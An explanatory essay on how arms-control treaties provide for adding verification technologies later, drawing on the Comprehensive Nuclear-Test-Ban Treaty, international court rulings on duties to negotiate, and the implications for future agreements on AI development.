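# Treaty clauses that commit parties to adopt future verification technologies

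## What these clauses are and why treaties need them

An adoption clause is a treaty provision that allows or obliges the parties to add verification tools that are not yet in use when they sign. Drafters include such clauses because governments may be ready to ban a weapon years before the instrument that would show whether everyone has complied works. Waiting for the instrument could mean losing the chance to agree, but if governments sign without providing for it, they will have to reopen the treaty later to add it. Reopening a treaty is slow, depends on states that may have changed their minds, and gives every party an occasion to raise other complaints.

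Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines it similarly and adds that verification is limited by its tools and depends on technical progress to stay effective. No system detects every violation, and UNIDIR's standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant one in time for the other parties to act.

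Negotiators usually settle verification together with the rest of a treaty, but sometimes they run out of time and leave it or its details until later. That can make a treaty easier to agree on but, as UNIDIR notes, can also endanger its implementation. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear weapon tests at 150 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the cap from 1976 but brought the treaty into force only in December 1990, with new verification protocols replacing the originals. Edward Ifft, one of the American negotiators, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that between those dates, estimates of explosive yield were too uncertain for scientists to refute charges of Soviet cheating.

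Agreements on AI would raise the same problem sharply. In a July 2026 letter, researchers at AI companies wrote that the world does not yet have the tools to pace frontier AI development deliberately (Fortune, 2026). Engineers are still building and testing methods for telling what kind of work AI chips are doing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that the firm is assembling on a single rack of chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that checking compliance with rules on data centres could become possible within a few years with serious effort, so governments that want limits sooner would have to sign first and add verification tools later.

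### The layers of a treaty

How hard it is to add a verification tool depends on where in the treaty it has to go. The main text contains the parties' promises, the bodies they set up and the rules for leaving. A protocol is a companion document that covers one subject in detail, often inspection. Annexes hold lists and tables, such as sites, substances or approved equipment. Operating manuals rank below all of these and contain working instructions for inspectors and technicians.

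CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the printed edition of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions, has these layers. The treaty has still not entered into force. In the main text, each party undertakes not to carry out any nuclear explosion. The protocol describes a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and an annex to the protocol names each station, including 50 in the primary seismic network. The manuals contain the technical requirements for each station. Unlike the manuals, the protocol and its annexes are integral parts of the treaty.

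An amendment changes the treaty itself and usually needs each party's consent or ratification (formal approval under a state's own constitutional rules). A technical change alters an annex, list or manual through a quicker procedure. To amend the test-ban treaty, a majority of the parties must first agree to hold a special conference. At the conference, a majority of all parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. According to an article-by-article analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each state can therefore block an amendment either by voting no or by voting yes and never ratifying. Even if a government wants the amendment, its legislature may refuse to approve it.

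For a technical change, the head of the secretariat has 60 days to assess the proposal, and the Executive Council, a smaller body of states, has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption, the change is approved unless a party objects within a further 90 days. It normally takes effect 180 days after the notice of approval, so the whole process takes about a year. This is a form of tacit acceptance, in which a change binds parties unless enough of them object by a deadline. Here one objection is enough, but it only sends the matter to the full conference of the parties, where two-thirds of those voting can approve the change if consensus fails. A single government can therefore block an amendment permanently but can only delay a technical change. Manuals are even easier to change. The secretariat rewrites them, the Council approves the changes, and the other parties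 receive a notice.

Parties accept the quicker procedures because they put less at risk. Adding stations to a list, for example, does not change what any party has promised. In return, each lower layer must stay within the limits set by the layers above it. A manual can explain how to run a sensor, but it cannot give inspectors a right of entry that the protocol does not allow. Placing a rule in a lower layer does not always make it easier to change. The test-ban treaty's inspection rules are in the protocol, but the parties can change them only by amendment because the drafters excluded that part of the protocol from the quicker procedure.

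Not all governments have welcomed simplified amendment procedures. In replies that the United Nations collected in the early 1980s, the Federal Republic of Germany held that changing technical details can and should be simple. Cuba saw a use for simplified procedures where technology quickly makes provisions obsolete, provided the parties could still formally approve the amendment. The Byelorussian Soviet Socialist Republic saw no need to change established practice.

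The best figures on how often treaties change come from environmental law. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements and found that 335 had rules on amendment. Parties had amended the agreements with such rules 1.42 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those without. Negotiators who expect change have more reason to write rules for it, so the gap does not prove that the rules cause the changes. More than half of the procedures let any state veto the adoption of an amendment. Annexes usually have a looser procedure, in which a majority can adopt a change and states that dislike it can opt out.

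When parties can stay out of later changes to a treaty, their obligations diverge. Parties to the Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lived toxic chemicals, added 20 substances to the original 12, but Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China 11. These differences may be tolerable for a list of chemicals, but they would do more damage to an inspection system, because states in arms control generally accept intrusion only if the others accept it equally. If inspectors may use a detector in nine countries but not in the tenth, the nine will soon want it withdrawn. According to FAS, one purpose of the test-ban treaty's amendment rule, under which a change binds all parties or none, is to avoid such a two-tier regime.

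### The five parts of an adoption clause

An adoption clause sets out in advance how a new verification tool will be brought into use. A complete clause has five parts: the candidate tool, the test it must pass, the body that decides, the legal effect of the decision, and the default outcome if the parties make no decision. Real clauses often lack one or more of these parts.

Take an invented treaty among twelve states that limits how many nuclear warheads each may keep. The depots hold sealed containers, which the owner declares either as warheads or as ordinary munitions. At signature nobody has a detector that can tell the two apart without exposing the design of the warhead. The drafters therefore write:

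> Any Party may submit to the Commission a detector for finding warheads in sealed containers. A laboratory appointed by the Commission shall test the detector against the criteria in Annex C. If the detector meets them, the Commission shall vote on adding it to the equipment list in Annex D; adoption requires two-thirds of the Parties. Inspectors may use the detector at every depot starting ninety days after adoption. If the Commission does not vote within six months of the test report, the detector shall be treated as adopted.

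The candidate tool is any detector that does the stated job. Describing the job leaves room for a method that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a treaty that named one device might need an amendment to allow a better one. The test-ban treaty's clause on new monitoring methods is similarly open and lists satellites and electromagnetic pulse monitoring only as examples. Drafters also have to say who may propose a tool. In the invented treaty any party may, though perhaps only two or three of the twelve have laboratories able to build one.

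The test is validation, which means showing through agreed trials that a tool detects what it should, rarely raises false alarms and does not reveal protected secrets. Suppose that under Annex C a detector must find at least 95 of every 100 hidden warheads and wrongly flag at most 1 in 100 ordinary containers. At a depot with 200 ordinary containers, a detector that only just meets the false-alarm limit will raise an average of two false alarms in every full sweep. If the errors are independent, only about 13 per cent of sweeps (0.99 to the power of 200) will have no false alarm. An honest party would face a false alarm in most inspections, so the annex would need a further step, such as a repeat measurement by another method, before an alarm could count as evidence. It would also need a rule on secrecy, perhaps that inspectors see a red or green light and no data. Technology can spare a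 state some visits by human inspectors, but UNIDIR warns that it can also be more intrusive than they are.

The commission decides whether to add a detector to the list, and its voting rule determines how many states can block one. Approval takes two-thirds of the twelve members, or eight votes, so five states together can block a detector. Under a consensus rule, one state could. The laboratory evaluates the detector separately, so a state can still refuse a working detector for political reasons, but it has to do so despite a passing result.

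The decision alters an annex, so it is a technical change and no national legislature has to vote on it. It binds all parties, including those that were outvoted, and after ninety days they must let inspectors bring in the detector. A weaker clause would let the commission only recommend detectors, and each party could then refuse to admit them.

Under this clause the detector goes on the list by default, so a state that wants to keep it out has to call a vote and find four allies. Without the clause's last sentence, that state could keep the detector out just by asking for more study year after year. But the six months run from the test report, so the default never takes effect if the commission never appoints a laboratory. One remedy is a backstop, a substitute measure that applies if the expected tool is late or rejected. Here it might let inspectors open five containers of their choice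 on each visit, which the owners of the warheads would probably dislike enough to want a working detector.

### A scale of strength

Two clauses can have all five parts and still differ greatly in what they oblige the parties to do. From weakest to strongest, the obligations are these:

- A duty to examine: the parties must study possible new tools. They can fulfil it with meetings and papers and then leave everything as it was. The test-ban treaty's clause on new monitoring methods starts from a duty of this kind.
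- A duty to negotiate: the parties must hold talks aimed at agreeing on a tool. A state that refuses to talk breaks the treaty. One that talks in earnest and does not agree has kept it.
- A duty to accept what a body approves: at signature the parties consent to the result of a later procedure, and a state that loses the vote must still admit the tool.
- A duty that starts by itself: the obligation begins on a trigger, meaning an event or date that, under the treaty text, starts a new duty. The trigger could be a fixed day, or a laboratory's certificate that the detector works. No further vote comes in between.

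The invented clause requires parties to accept whatever the commission approves. If the commission does not vote within six months, the duty to accept takes effect automatically.

Stronger duties are harder to stall, but states are also more reluctant to accept them. A state that commits to a tool it has never seen cannot know what the tool will cost or reveal, and UNIDIR lists fear of intrusion as one reason some states stay out of treaties. Large powers seem especially careful to keep their veto. In Bélanger and Morin's sample, agreements that include the United States or Russia tend to require every party's consent to a change. Agreements that include China tend towards majority rules, partly because China has joined fewer small agreements, where vetoes are most common.

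According to the UN General Assembly's *Verification in all its aspects, including the role of the United Nations* (2007), a report by a panel of government experts, the parties to a treaty may jointly introduce new methods and technologies, subject to their own ratification procedures. On a strict reading, legislatures would have to approve every new detector. But a legislature that ratifies an adoption clause consents in advance to the procedure for adding detectors, along with the rest of the treaty. The strength of this argument depends on how much the parties could foresee. A state has fair grounds to commit early to a detector whose purpose, error rates and secrecy limits it has read in an annex, but far weaker grounds to commit to whatever a commission may later prefer.

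## How binding a promise to agree later is

In international law, a promise to agree on something later can be a promise to negotiate (*pactum de negotiando*) or a promise to conclude an agreement (*pactum de contrahendo*). A state can keep the first even if the talks fail, but the second obliges it to reach an agreement with the other parties.

Lawyers also distinguish duties of effort from duties of result. A doctor usually owes a patient careful treatment, while a courier owes delivery. In the invented warhead treaty, a duty of effort would require the parties to test detectors seriously, and a duty of result would require them to put a working detector into the depots. A promise to negotiate is a duty of effort, and a promise to conclude an agreement is broadly a duty of result. Mik (2020), in *Pactum de negotiando and pactum de contrahendo as international obligations*, argues for keeping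 the two promises separate, but quotes the jurist Ulrich Beyerlin, who saw no practical use in doing so. The difference matters for verification because it determines whether anyone has broken the treaty if a commission meets for ten years and approves nothing.

Either promise is legally binding once it is in a treaty, and a state that breaks it is legally responsible to the other parties. But Mik stresses that such a promise cannot be presumed. Framework treaties, which set general aims and leave the details to later protocols, do not automatically oblige their parties to negotiate those protocols.

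### What the courts have ruled

The oldest of the leading rulings concerns a railway between Vilna (now Vilnius) and the port of Libau. The First World War destroyed the track, a Polish general occupied Vilna in 1920, and Lithuania refused to reopen its part of the line. In December 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that Poland and Lithuania negotiate directly, and both accepted. Their talks in 1928 achieved nothing on railways. Poland then argued that Lithuania, by accepting the recommendation, had promised to reach an agreement and so had to open the line.

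The Permanent Court of International Justice held in *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931) that both governments had to start talks and pursue them as far as possible with a view to agreement, but that neither had to reach one. Lithuania did not have to conclude the technical agreements that trains needed in order to run. The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) reported that the opinion was unanimous, so even the Polish judge had voted against Poland's case.

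Poland also relied on the League's founding treaty, in which members promised to secure freedom of transit in accordance with existing or future conventions. The Court held that only such a convention, not the general promise, could create a specific duty such as opening a particular line.

The International Court of Justice (1969) explained what honest negotiation requires in a dispute between West Germany and two neighbours, Denmark and the Netherlands, over how to divide the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted a line equally distant from the neighbouring coasts, which would have reduced West Germany's share because its coast curves inward. The Court held that the parties had to make their negotiations meaningful, and that they would fail to do so if either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The talks of 1965 and 1966 had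 fallen short of this standard, even though Denmark and the Netherlands sincerely believed that the law required their method and so saw no reason to depart from it. The ruling led only to new negotiations, based on principles that the Court had set out.

In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, each party "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. Read alone, those words require only an effort to agree. In its nuclear weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice (1996) nevertheless found an obligation to achieve "a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, and unanimously concluded that states must bring the negotiations to a conclusion as well as pursue them. The judges cited the principle of good faith and a long series of unanimous UN resolutions, but explained only briefly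 why a promise to negotiate also obliges states to reach a result.

The International Court of Justice's opinion on nuclear weapons is the best precedent for reading a strong duty into a weak clause, but it has had limited practical effect. The opinion was advisory, and Article VI contains no deadline and names no body that could declare a failure to comply. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) traces the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons partly to the opinion and to Article VI. That treaty has been in force since January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

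In 2018 the Court returned to a stricter reading. Bolivia, which had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, asked the judges only to declare that Chile had to negotiate with it over a coastline. Bolivia lost by 12 votes to three, according to Oman Observer's *World court sinks Bolivia bid for sea access via Chile*. Under the International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), a duty to negotiate needs the same proof as any other legal duty, which means that the wording, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that the parties intended to bind themselves.

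None of Bolivia's documents passed this test. In 1920 Chile said it was willing to seek an outlet to the sea for Bolivia, and in 1950 it said it was open to direct talks. In 1975 the two presidents undertook to "continue the dialogue", and a 2006 agenda simply listed "the maritime issue". The judges read all of these as political statements that, even taken together, created no duty.

A duty to negotiate does not generally include a duty to agree, but parties may choose to create one. The judgment in Bolivia v. Chile kept the 1996 reading of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of that choice. Chile had also argued that, even if it had once owed Bolivia negotiations, the serious talks of 1975 to 1978 had discharged the duty. The Court found no duty, so it did not need to decide that point. Drafters of an adoption clause should state whether the duty to negotiate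 starts afresh with each new verification tool.

### What would breach an adoption clause

These rulings apply to two phrases in the test-ban treaty's clause on new monitoring methods. Each party "undertakes to cooperate" in examining additional technologies, and new measures are added to the treaty's provisions "when agreed".

"Undertakes" is the language of legal commitment, so the first phrase would probably pass the test that Bolivia's documents failed. It commits a state to examine new tools. A government would break that commitment by boycotting every study or by refusing, without giving reasons, to look at any proposal, but not by sending experts, reading the results and concluding that the tool was too costly. Whether a party must also propose studies is less clear. Rogoff's *The Obligation to Negotiate in International Law* (1994) discusses the same question about negotiation, namely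 whether a state must seek talks itself or only respond when another asks.

The closest guide to a duty to examine is Australia's court case against Japan, which was killing whales in the Southern Ocean under research permits. By then, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *The laws of whaling*, scientists could get much of the same information from satellite tagging, small tissue samples, photographs and underwater listening. The International Court of Justice (2014) found that Japan's research plan should have included some analysis of whether such methods were feasible. The underlying duty, as the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2014-5* (2014) summarises it, is that parties should give due regard to recommendations that call for an assessment of alternatives, because they must cooperate with the commission and its scientists.

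Japan did not have to adopt the newer methods, and the judges accepted that these could not supply all the data it wanted. But its failure to study them counted against it when the Court asked whether killing on that scale was reasonable for research. A duty to examine new methods therefore has more force when a state that neglects it risks losing a permission it values. An arms treaty could copy this by letting a party keep a site closed to inspectors only while it takes part in trials of a less intrusive detector.

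The majority in the whaling case was more lenient about Japan's duty to give the commission information about its permits. *Separate opinion of Judge Bhandari* dissents on that point. It accepts that Japan might have complied in form, but argues that compliance in substance required information that was updated as the programme changed. The same dispute would arise under an adoption clause if a party filed a two-page paper each year and claimed that this met its duty to cooperate.

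The phrase "when agreed" obliges a party to even less. Like the League's reference to conventions that its members would conclude later, it leaves the specific duty to a future agreement, so a party has nothing specific to breach until then. The phrase also sets no date, though "when" may sound more expectant than "if". Other qualifying words can remove even the duty to negotiate. Mik cites a 2011 arbitration between an investor and Romania, under a treaty that called for the two sides to settle disputes amicably "if possible". The tribunal found no duty to negotiate, since Romania could reasonably have believed that a settlement was not possible.

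If a court found a breach, it could declare that the state had broken its promise and send it back to the talks, but it could not add a detector to the list, because the parties never agreed to add one. English courts generally refuse to enforce a bare promise between businesses to negotiate, partly because it is hard to establish what the other side lost when the talks failed. A party to an arms treaty would have the same trouble proving what it lost by not having a detector that might never have been approved.

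The injured party would also have to get its case before a court. Bolivia could sue at the International Court of Justice because it and Chile had both joined a 1948 treaty that gave the Court jurisdiction, and the North Sea states went there by agreement. Under the test-ban treaty, a dispute can go to the Court only if both sides consent, so a state accused of stalling could decline. Retaliation would be a poor substitute. Lithuania defended the closed railway as a peaceful reprisal over Vilna, but the judges never had to rule on that argument. In a verification treaty, a party that retaliated by withholding its own data would leave everyone with less evidence.

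Drafters can avoid most of these problems by stating in the treaty what happens if talks fail. They can name someone to break a deadlock or set a default that applies without agreement, and either leaves a state with much less to gain by stalling. Mik gives an example of each from other fields. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany and Poland to conclude certain conventions within a year and let the League's Council settle the terms if they disagreed. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea generally bars neighbouring states from extending their territorial waters past a median line unless they agree otherwise.

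### The blank-cheque objection

If a treaty requires a state to accept any verification tool a commission later approves, critics can object that the state agreed to the tool without knowing what it would be.

The argument is that states owe treaty duties because they have agreed to them, and a government that accepts "any method the commission approves" cannot know whether it is agreeing to satellite photographs or to devices inside its data centres. *Treaty-Following AI*, for example, proposes AI agents that refuse any order that would breach a designated treaty. If a state had promised to admit "technical means of assuring compliance", a majority might ask it to install such agents in its own military.

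National ratification rules add a constitutional argument against letting a commission add inspection methods by majority vote, and the argument is clearest in the United States. An American president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always stop one. The Senate voted down the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. If a commission could later add an inspection method by majority vote, it would create a duty on which no senator had voted and which 34 senators could not block.

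In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a U.S. federal appeals court held that decisions adopted by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, after the United States ratified it were not law that federal courts could enforce. The court warned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional questions about delegating power to an international body. Other parties would have to press for compliance through diplomacy. Inspectors might therefore need an act of Congress, as well as the treaty commission's vote, to bring a newly approved detector into a private American plant.

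The basic reply is that a legislature consents to the procedure when it ratifies the treaty, much as it does at home when it passes a clean air law and leaves an agency to set the emission limits. But a legislature that dislikes the agency's rules can change the law, while it cannot rewrite a treaty alone. The treaty itself therefore has to include protection against unwelcome later decisions, and drafters have several ways to provide it.

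Limits on scope, such as those on purpose and secrecy in the hypothetical warhead treaty, are the best answer to the objection because they let a legislature judge the worst case before it votes. Any device outside the limits would need an amendment. Someone must still decide whether a new device falls within them, and the limits offer little protection if the commission that wants the device makes that decision. A separate legal panel would be a better judge.

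Under tacit acceptance, a government has a period in which to object, so it can see the actual device before it has to accept it. The test-ban treaty's procedure for technical changes allows 90 days, which may be too short for a legislature to hold hearings and vote.

National security exceptions let a state refuse a verification tool at particular places. US law restricts one nuclear inspection method, wide-area environmental sampling, in this way. But if the state alone decides when the exception applies, its duty to accept the tool becomes almost as weak as a duty to accept it "if possible". The clause could make refusal less attractive by requiring the refusing state to provide equivalent evidence by another method.

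The last protection is the right to withdraw. A party may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so a commitment to adopt future tools could not bind it forever. States do use such rights, as Japan did when it left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. But a state that leaves to escape one detector also gives up its right to inspect everyone else, and the other parties can no longer monitor its weapons. A commission would probably hesitate to force a tool on a large power that might leave. Small states have less leverage, which gives them more reason to insist on limits in the treaty text.

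## The test-ban treaty's clause on new monitoring methods

Article IV, paragraph 11 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty obliges the parties to study new monitoring methods together. But they can add a new technology to the treaty's network only by amendment, and any party can block an amendment.

The treaty's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System, uses four technologies. Seismic stations record shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound travelling through the oceans, infrasound stations measure very low-pitched sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive material. The host countries own and run the stations, which send their data to a centre in Vienna.

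### What the parties undertake

In the treaty text published by CTBTO, each party "undertakes to cooperate" with the treaty's organisation and the other parties in improving the existing system and in examining the "verification potential" of additional technologies, "such as electromagnetic pulse monitoring or satellite monitoring".

The paragraph does not specify who starts this work, appoint a laboratory, set a test that new methods must pass or give a deadline for studies. Under other articles, the annual Conference of all the parties must review scientific developments that could affect the treaty, and it may direct the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, to set up an advisory board of independent scientists. The Director-General may also form temporary expert groups after consulting the Executive Council, which has 51 member states.

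The parties examine new technologies in order to develop specific measures "when appropriate". Nobody is responsible for deciding when that is, so each government can judge for itself. The measures must also serve "efficient and cost-effective verification", so a reluctant state can object that a method is too expensive even if it works.

Under paragraph 11, measures "shall, when agreed, be incorporated" in the treaty, its protocol or, if appropriate, the operational manuals. The "shall" adds little for a new technology, because the parties agree to one by amending the treaty, which is nearly the same act as incorporating it. The clause probably doesn't oblige a state that votes for an amendment to ratify it, though a lawyer might argue that such a state has "agreed" to the amendment and so must ratify it. Paragraph 11 sends the measures through Article VII, on amendments, where voting and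 ratifying are separate decisions. It also seems unlikely that the drafters meant to bind national legislatures with two words in a clause about research.

Of the five parts of a complete adoption clause, the treaty's clause most clearly lacks the test. The default is also weak, because the network keeps its four technologies if the parties do nothing. A state that is content with the 1996 system therefore does not have to argue for it.

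### Why the text names satellites and electromagnetic pulse

Russia first proposed that the treaty start with a practical minimum of equipment and add new methods over time, according to *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations, published by UNIDIR. Many non-aligned states came to support this "evolutionary" approach. France, the United Kingdom and the United States immediately opposed it, arguing that it amounted to open-ended verification. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German diplomat who first chaired the working group on verification, had asked delegations whether an evolutionary treaty should provide both a mechanism and resources for developing other techniques. Paragraph 11 provides a modest mechanism but no funding for that work.

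In 1994 the negotiators compared seven technologies. They eventually adopted four and left out satellites, ground-based optical sensors, and ground-based sensors for electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion in or above the atmosphere. China, with support from Pakistan, wanted around 60 pulse sensors, as well as satellites paid for by all the parties. It argued that both were essential for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space, and that they would make the infrasound stations unnecessary.

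Most delegations thought that satellites built only for this treaty would cost far too much, and that the organisation could get what it needed from national and commercial ones. The pulse sensors attracted wider interest because China put their cost fairly low. But lightning also produces radio pulses, and other experts doubted that the software China suggested could tell lightning from explosions. Lightning flashes roughly 1.4 billion times a year around the world, so if the network recorded every flash and the software misread one in a million, it would raise about 1,400 false alarms a year. Checking each alarm against the other stations would remove many of them, but an explosion in space might leave little for those stations to record.

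Cost and lightning only partly explain why China pressed so hard for satellite monitoring. The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions* connects the proposal with a dispute over national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites, sensors and similar equipment. China and Pakistan did not want evidence from this equipment to count, because only a few states had it and they could choose what to reveal. The United States insisted that such evidence count and called the issue a "treaty breaker", partly because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might otherwise tell the Senate that nobody could verify the treaty. Since everyone accepted that satellite pictures were useful, China had little choice but to ask for shared satellites if it rejected national ones.

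Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the talks in their last year, left both technologies out of the network but named them in paragraph 11. China accepted this and dropped its objection to infrasound. Naming the technologies looks like a consolation, and the negotiators responded similarly when China wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions for civil purposes. The treaty bans these explosions, but its review article lets a party raise the matter later. Permitting them would require a consensus and then an amendment. In both cases China could tell its own officials that the question remained open, although the other states could veto any change.

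### A satellite network and a moved station

Under paragraph 23 of Article IV, adding any monitoring technology requires the full amendment procedure in Article VII, paragraphs 1 to 6. Paragraph 24 treats changes in the number of stations, or in details such as a station's location, as technical changes, which follow the quicker procedure in paragraphs 7 and 8 of Article VII.

| | Adding satellite monitoring | Moving one seismic station |
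|---|---|---|
| First step | A majority of the parties must support holding an amendment conference within 30 days | The Director-General evaluates the proposal within 60 days |
| Consent needed beforehand | None | The states directly affected must agree |
| Vote | A majority of all parties in favour and none against | Two-thirds of the Council (34 of 51) recommends it, and no party objects within 90 days |
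| Effect of one party's opposition | The proposal fails | The Conference decides, by two-thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus |
| Ratification | Every state that voted in favour | None |
| Start | 30 days after the last required ratification | As a rule, when the Director-General announces approval |

Suppose the treaty is in force with 180 parties and one of them proposes a satellite network. At least 91 must first back a conference. At the conference, 120 vote in favour and 60 abstain, which is enough because an abstention is not a vote against. All 120 supporters must then ratify the amendment before it takes effect. If each has a 99 per cent chance of ratifying within ten years, and the chances are independent, the probability that all 120 do so is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30 per cent. With the minimum of 91 votes in favour, it would be about 40 per cent. A government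 that likes the proposal but doubts its parliament would ratify it would therefore do better to abstain if a majority is assured without its vote, since the amendment would still bind it once in force.

Late in the negotiations, states quarrelled over the location of seismic stations. In January 1996 Russia asked for extra stations near the other nuclear powers' test sites, and China objected that its site at Lop Nor was already monitored more closely than the global average. UNIDIR recounts that the United States brokered a settlement that moved one planned station from California to Nevada and another, in Kazakhstan, closer to the Chinese border.

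If the parties later wanted to move the Kazakh station closer still, they could use the quick route. Kazakhstan would have to agree, and the Director-General would give the Council a technical evaluation, a cost estimate and a report on consultations with the affected states. If the Council supported the move and no one objected, it could take effect in six to eight months. If China objected, the Conference would have to wait 24 hours while its president looked for a consensus, and could then approve the move by a two-thirds vote.

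China might have a better argument, however. The treaty requires the agreement of "those States directly affected" but does not define them. Kazakhstan, as the host, is plainly one. If the phrase also covers a country whose test site would be monitored more closely, China can veto the quick route. Limiting the phrase to hosts seems more natural, because the surrounding provisions deal with running and paying for stations, but a government with a test site nearby would surely contest that reading.

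The parties could double the number of infrasound stations by technical change, but they would need an amendment to install a single pulse sensor. Removing a technology also requires an amendment, so removing the infrasound network, which China once thought unnecessary, would be as hard as adding satellites. Even specialists have confused the two procedures. The Acronym Institute describes paragraph 11 as a way to add satellites by consensus of the Executive Council, without an amendment conference, but paragraph 23 rules that out.

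A new technology changes what the parties can learn about one another, which explains the stricter rule better than cost does. States that feared open-ended verification in 1994 would hardly have let two-thirds of a conference decide on such a change. A satellite system would raise every government's contribution, because the organisation pays for most of the network and members share the bill on the United Nations scale. But 60 more infrasound stations would raise contributions too, and those can go through the quick route.

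### The rule on noble gases

The treaty's protocol contains a stronger provision for adopting one method, noble gas detection. Noble gases such as xenon and argon hardly react with other substances, so after an underground explosion they can seep up through rock that traps radioactive particles. Detecting them can show that a suspicious tremor was a nuclear explosion, which seismic data alone may leave in doubt.

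Every delegation in the expert group on radionuclides except China eventually wanted these detectors in the network. They expected the detectors to help identify an explosion within about ten days, and to catch a tester who had muffled the shock by firing in a large cavern. China's experts argued that the detectors would add a lot to the cost and would help with underground tests only if they stood very close to the site. China proposed leaving the matter for later study, an approach much like the one Russia had recommended for the whole system.

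Later experience supports both sides to some extent. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, a detector at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up xenon that scientists traced to the test site, more than 7,000 kilometres away, so distance matters less than China's experts believed. But no station found any xenon from the second test, in 2009, and a well-sealed explosion may release nothing to detect.

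The negotiators compromised by requiring only half the network to detect noble gases at first. The protocol, as posted on the Federation of American Scientists website, requires all 80 radionuclide stations to be able to measure radioactive particles, and 40 of them to be able to measure noble gases as well when the treaty enters into force. The Conference approves the choice of those 40 at its initial session, on the recommendation of the body preparing for the treaty. The Director-General then reports on how to equip the rest, and at its first regular annual session the Conference must decide on a plan to extend noble gas detection to all 80 stations.

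This rule binds the parties much more tightly than paragraph 11. It specifies the technology, the body that must decide and the meeting at which it must do so. The parties have already accepted the goal, so they need no amendment. A plan counts as a matter of substance. If all 180 parties in the earlier example voted, 120 could adopt it and 61 could block it.

The rule still has gaps. The Conference must decide on a plan, but the protocol sets no deadline for equipping the last station, so a forty-year schedule would arguably comply. The protocol also has no default, so if no plan won consensus or a two-thirds majority, 40 stations would remain without noble gas detectors until the Conference adopted one. A sentence requiring detectors at, say, ten more stations a year in the meantime would have closed that gap.

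The negotiators could accept a timetable for noble-gas monitoring, but only a study for satellites, because they already knew what the noble-gas detectors measured, where they would stand and roughly what they would cost. The detectors would go into stations that host countries had agreed to accept for other reasons. China was almost alone in its doubts about them, and it gave way in the final round of bargaining. A satellite system would have been entirely new, and most delegations opposed it.

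### Ways around the clause

A state that has satellites can use them without amending the treaty. Any party may request an on-site inspection, and paragraph 37 of Article IV allows it to base the request on data from the monitoring network, its own national technical means or both. The article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website lists reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations with other kinds of sensor among those means. Both technologies named in paragraph 11 can therefore already help to start an inspection if a state operates them itself.

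A state can use its own information to support a request for an inspection only if it obtained that information in line with generally recognised principles of international law, a condition that Russia took to exclude espionage. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must then vote for the inspection, and the Acronym Institute expected them to find data from the shared network more persuasive than one government's pictures. The arrangement also preserves the inequality that China complained of, because a country without satellites can receive all the data from the treaty's stations but has no right to see another country's images. Commercial imagery, which any government can now buy, has narrowed that gap since 1996 but has not closed it.

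States may also offer data from national stations outside the network. If a state pays for the secretariat to certify a station and the Council agrees, the station becomes a "cooperating national facility". The Vienna data centre must call on the station's data when a party asks for help in clarifying an event or considering an inspection request. It is unclear whether a satellite could qualify. A station has to meet the technical requirements in the monitoring network's manuals, and the network has no satellites and therefore no manual for them. The Council can approve new manuals, but opponents would reply that a satellite manual would introduce a technology that requires an amendment without going through one.

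The parties have much more freedom within the four listed technologies. Using a more sensitive seismometer still counts as seismic monitoring, so adopting one requires only that the Council approve a change to the manuals. The protocol also obliges a state that hosts a station to change equipment and procedures as needed "to meet agreed requirements". If "agreed" means approved by the Council, the host must meet any requirements the Council approves. But the wording also allows a host to argue that the requirements bind it only if it has agreed to them itself.

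Software is even easier to change. The protocol requires the data centre to keep improving its technical capabilities as it gains experience. A party can also have the centre install the party's own programs, which may calculate signal features that the manual does not mention. The results count as that party's work, not the organisation's finding, but other parties can examine the method in use before deciding whether to adopt it for everyone.

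These improvements can make the network better at what it already does, but they cannot fill the gap that China pointed to, because no infrasound microphone, however good, can detect an explosion in space.

### A clause that nobody has yet been able to use

The treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. They include India, whose ambassador told the UN General Assembly in 1996 that it would never sign, "not now, nor later". The United States, China, Pakistan and North Korea are also among those that have not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

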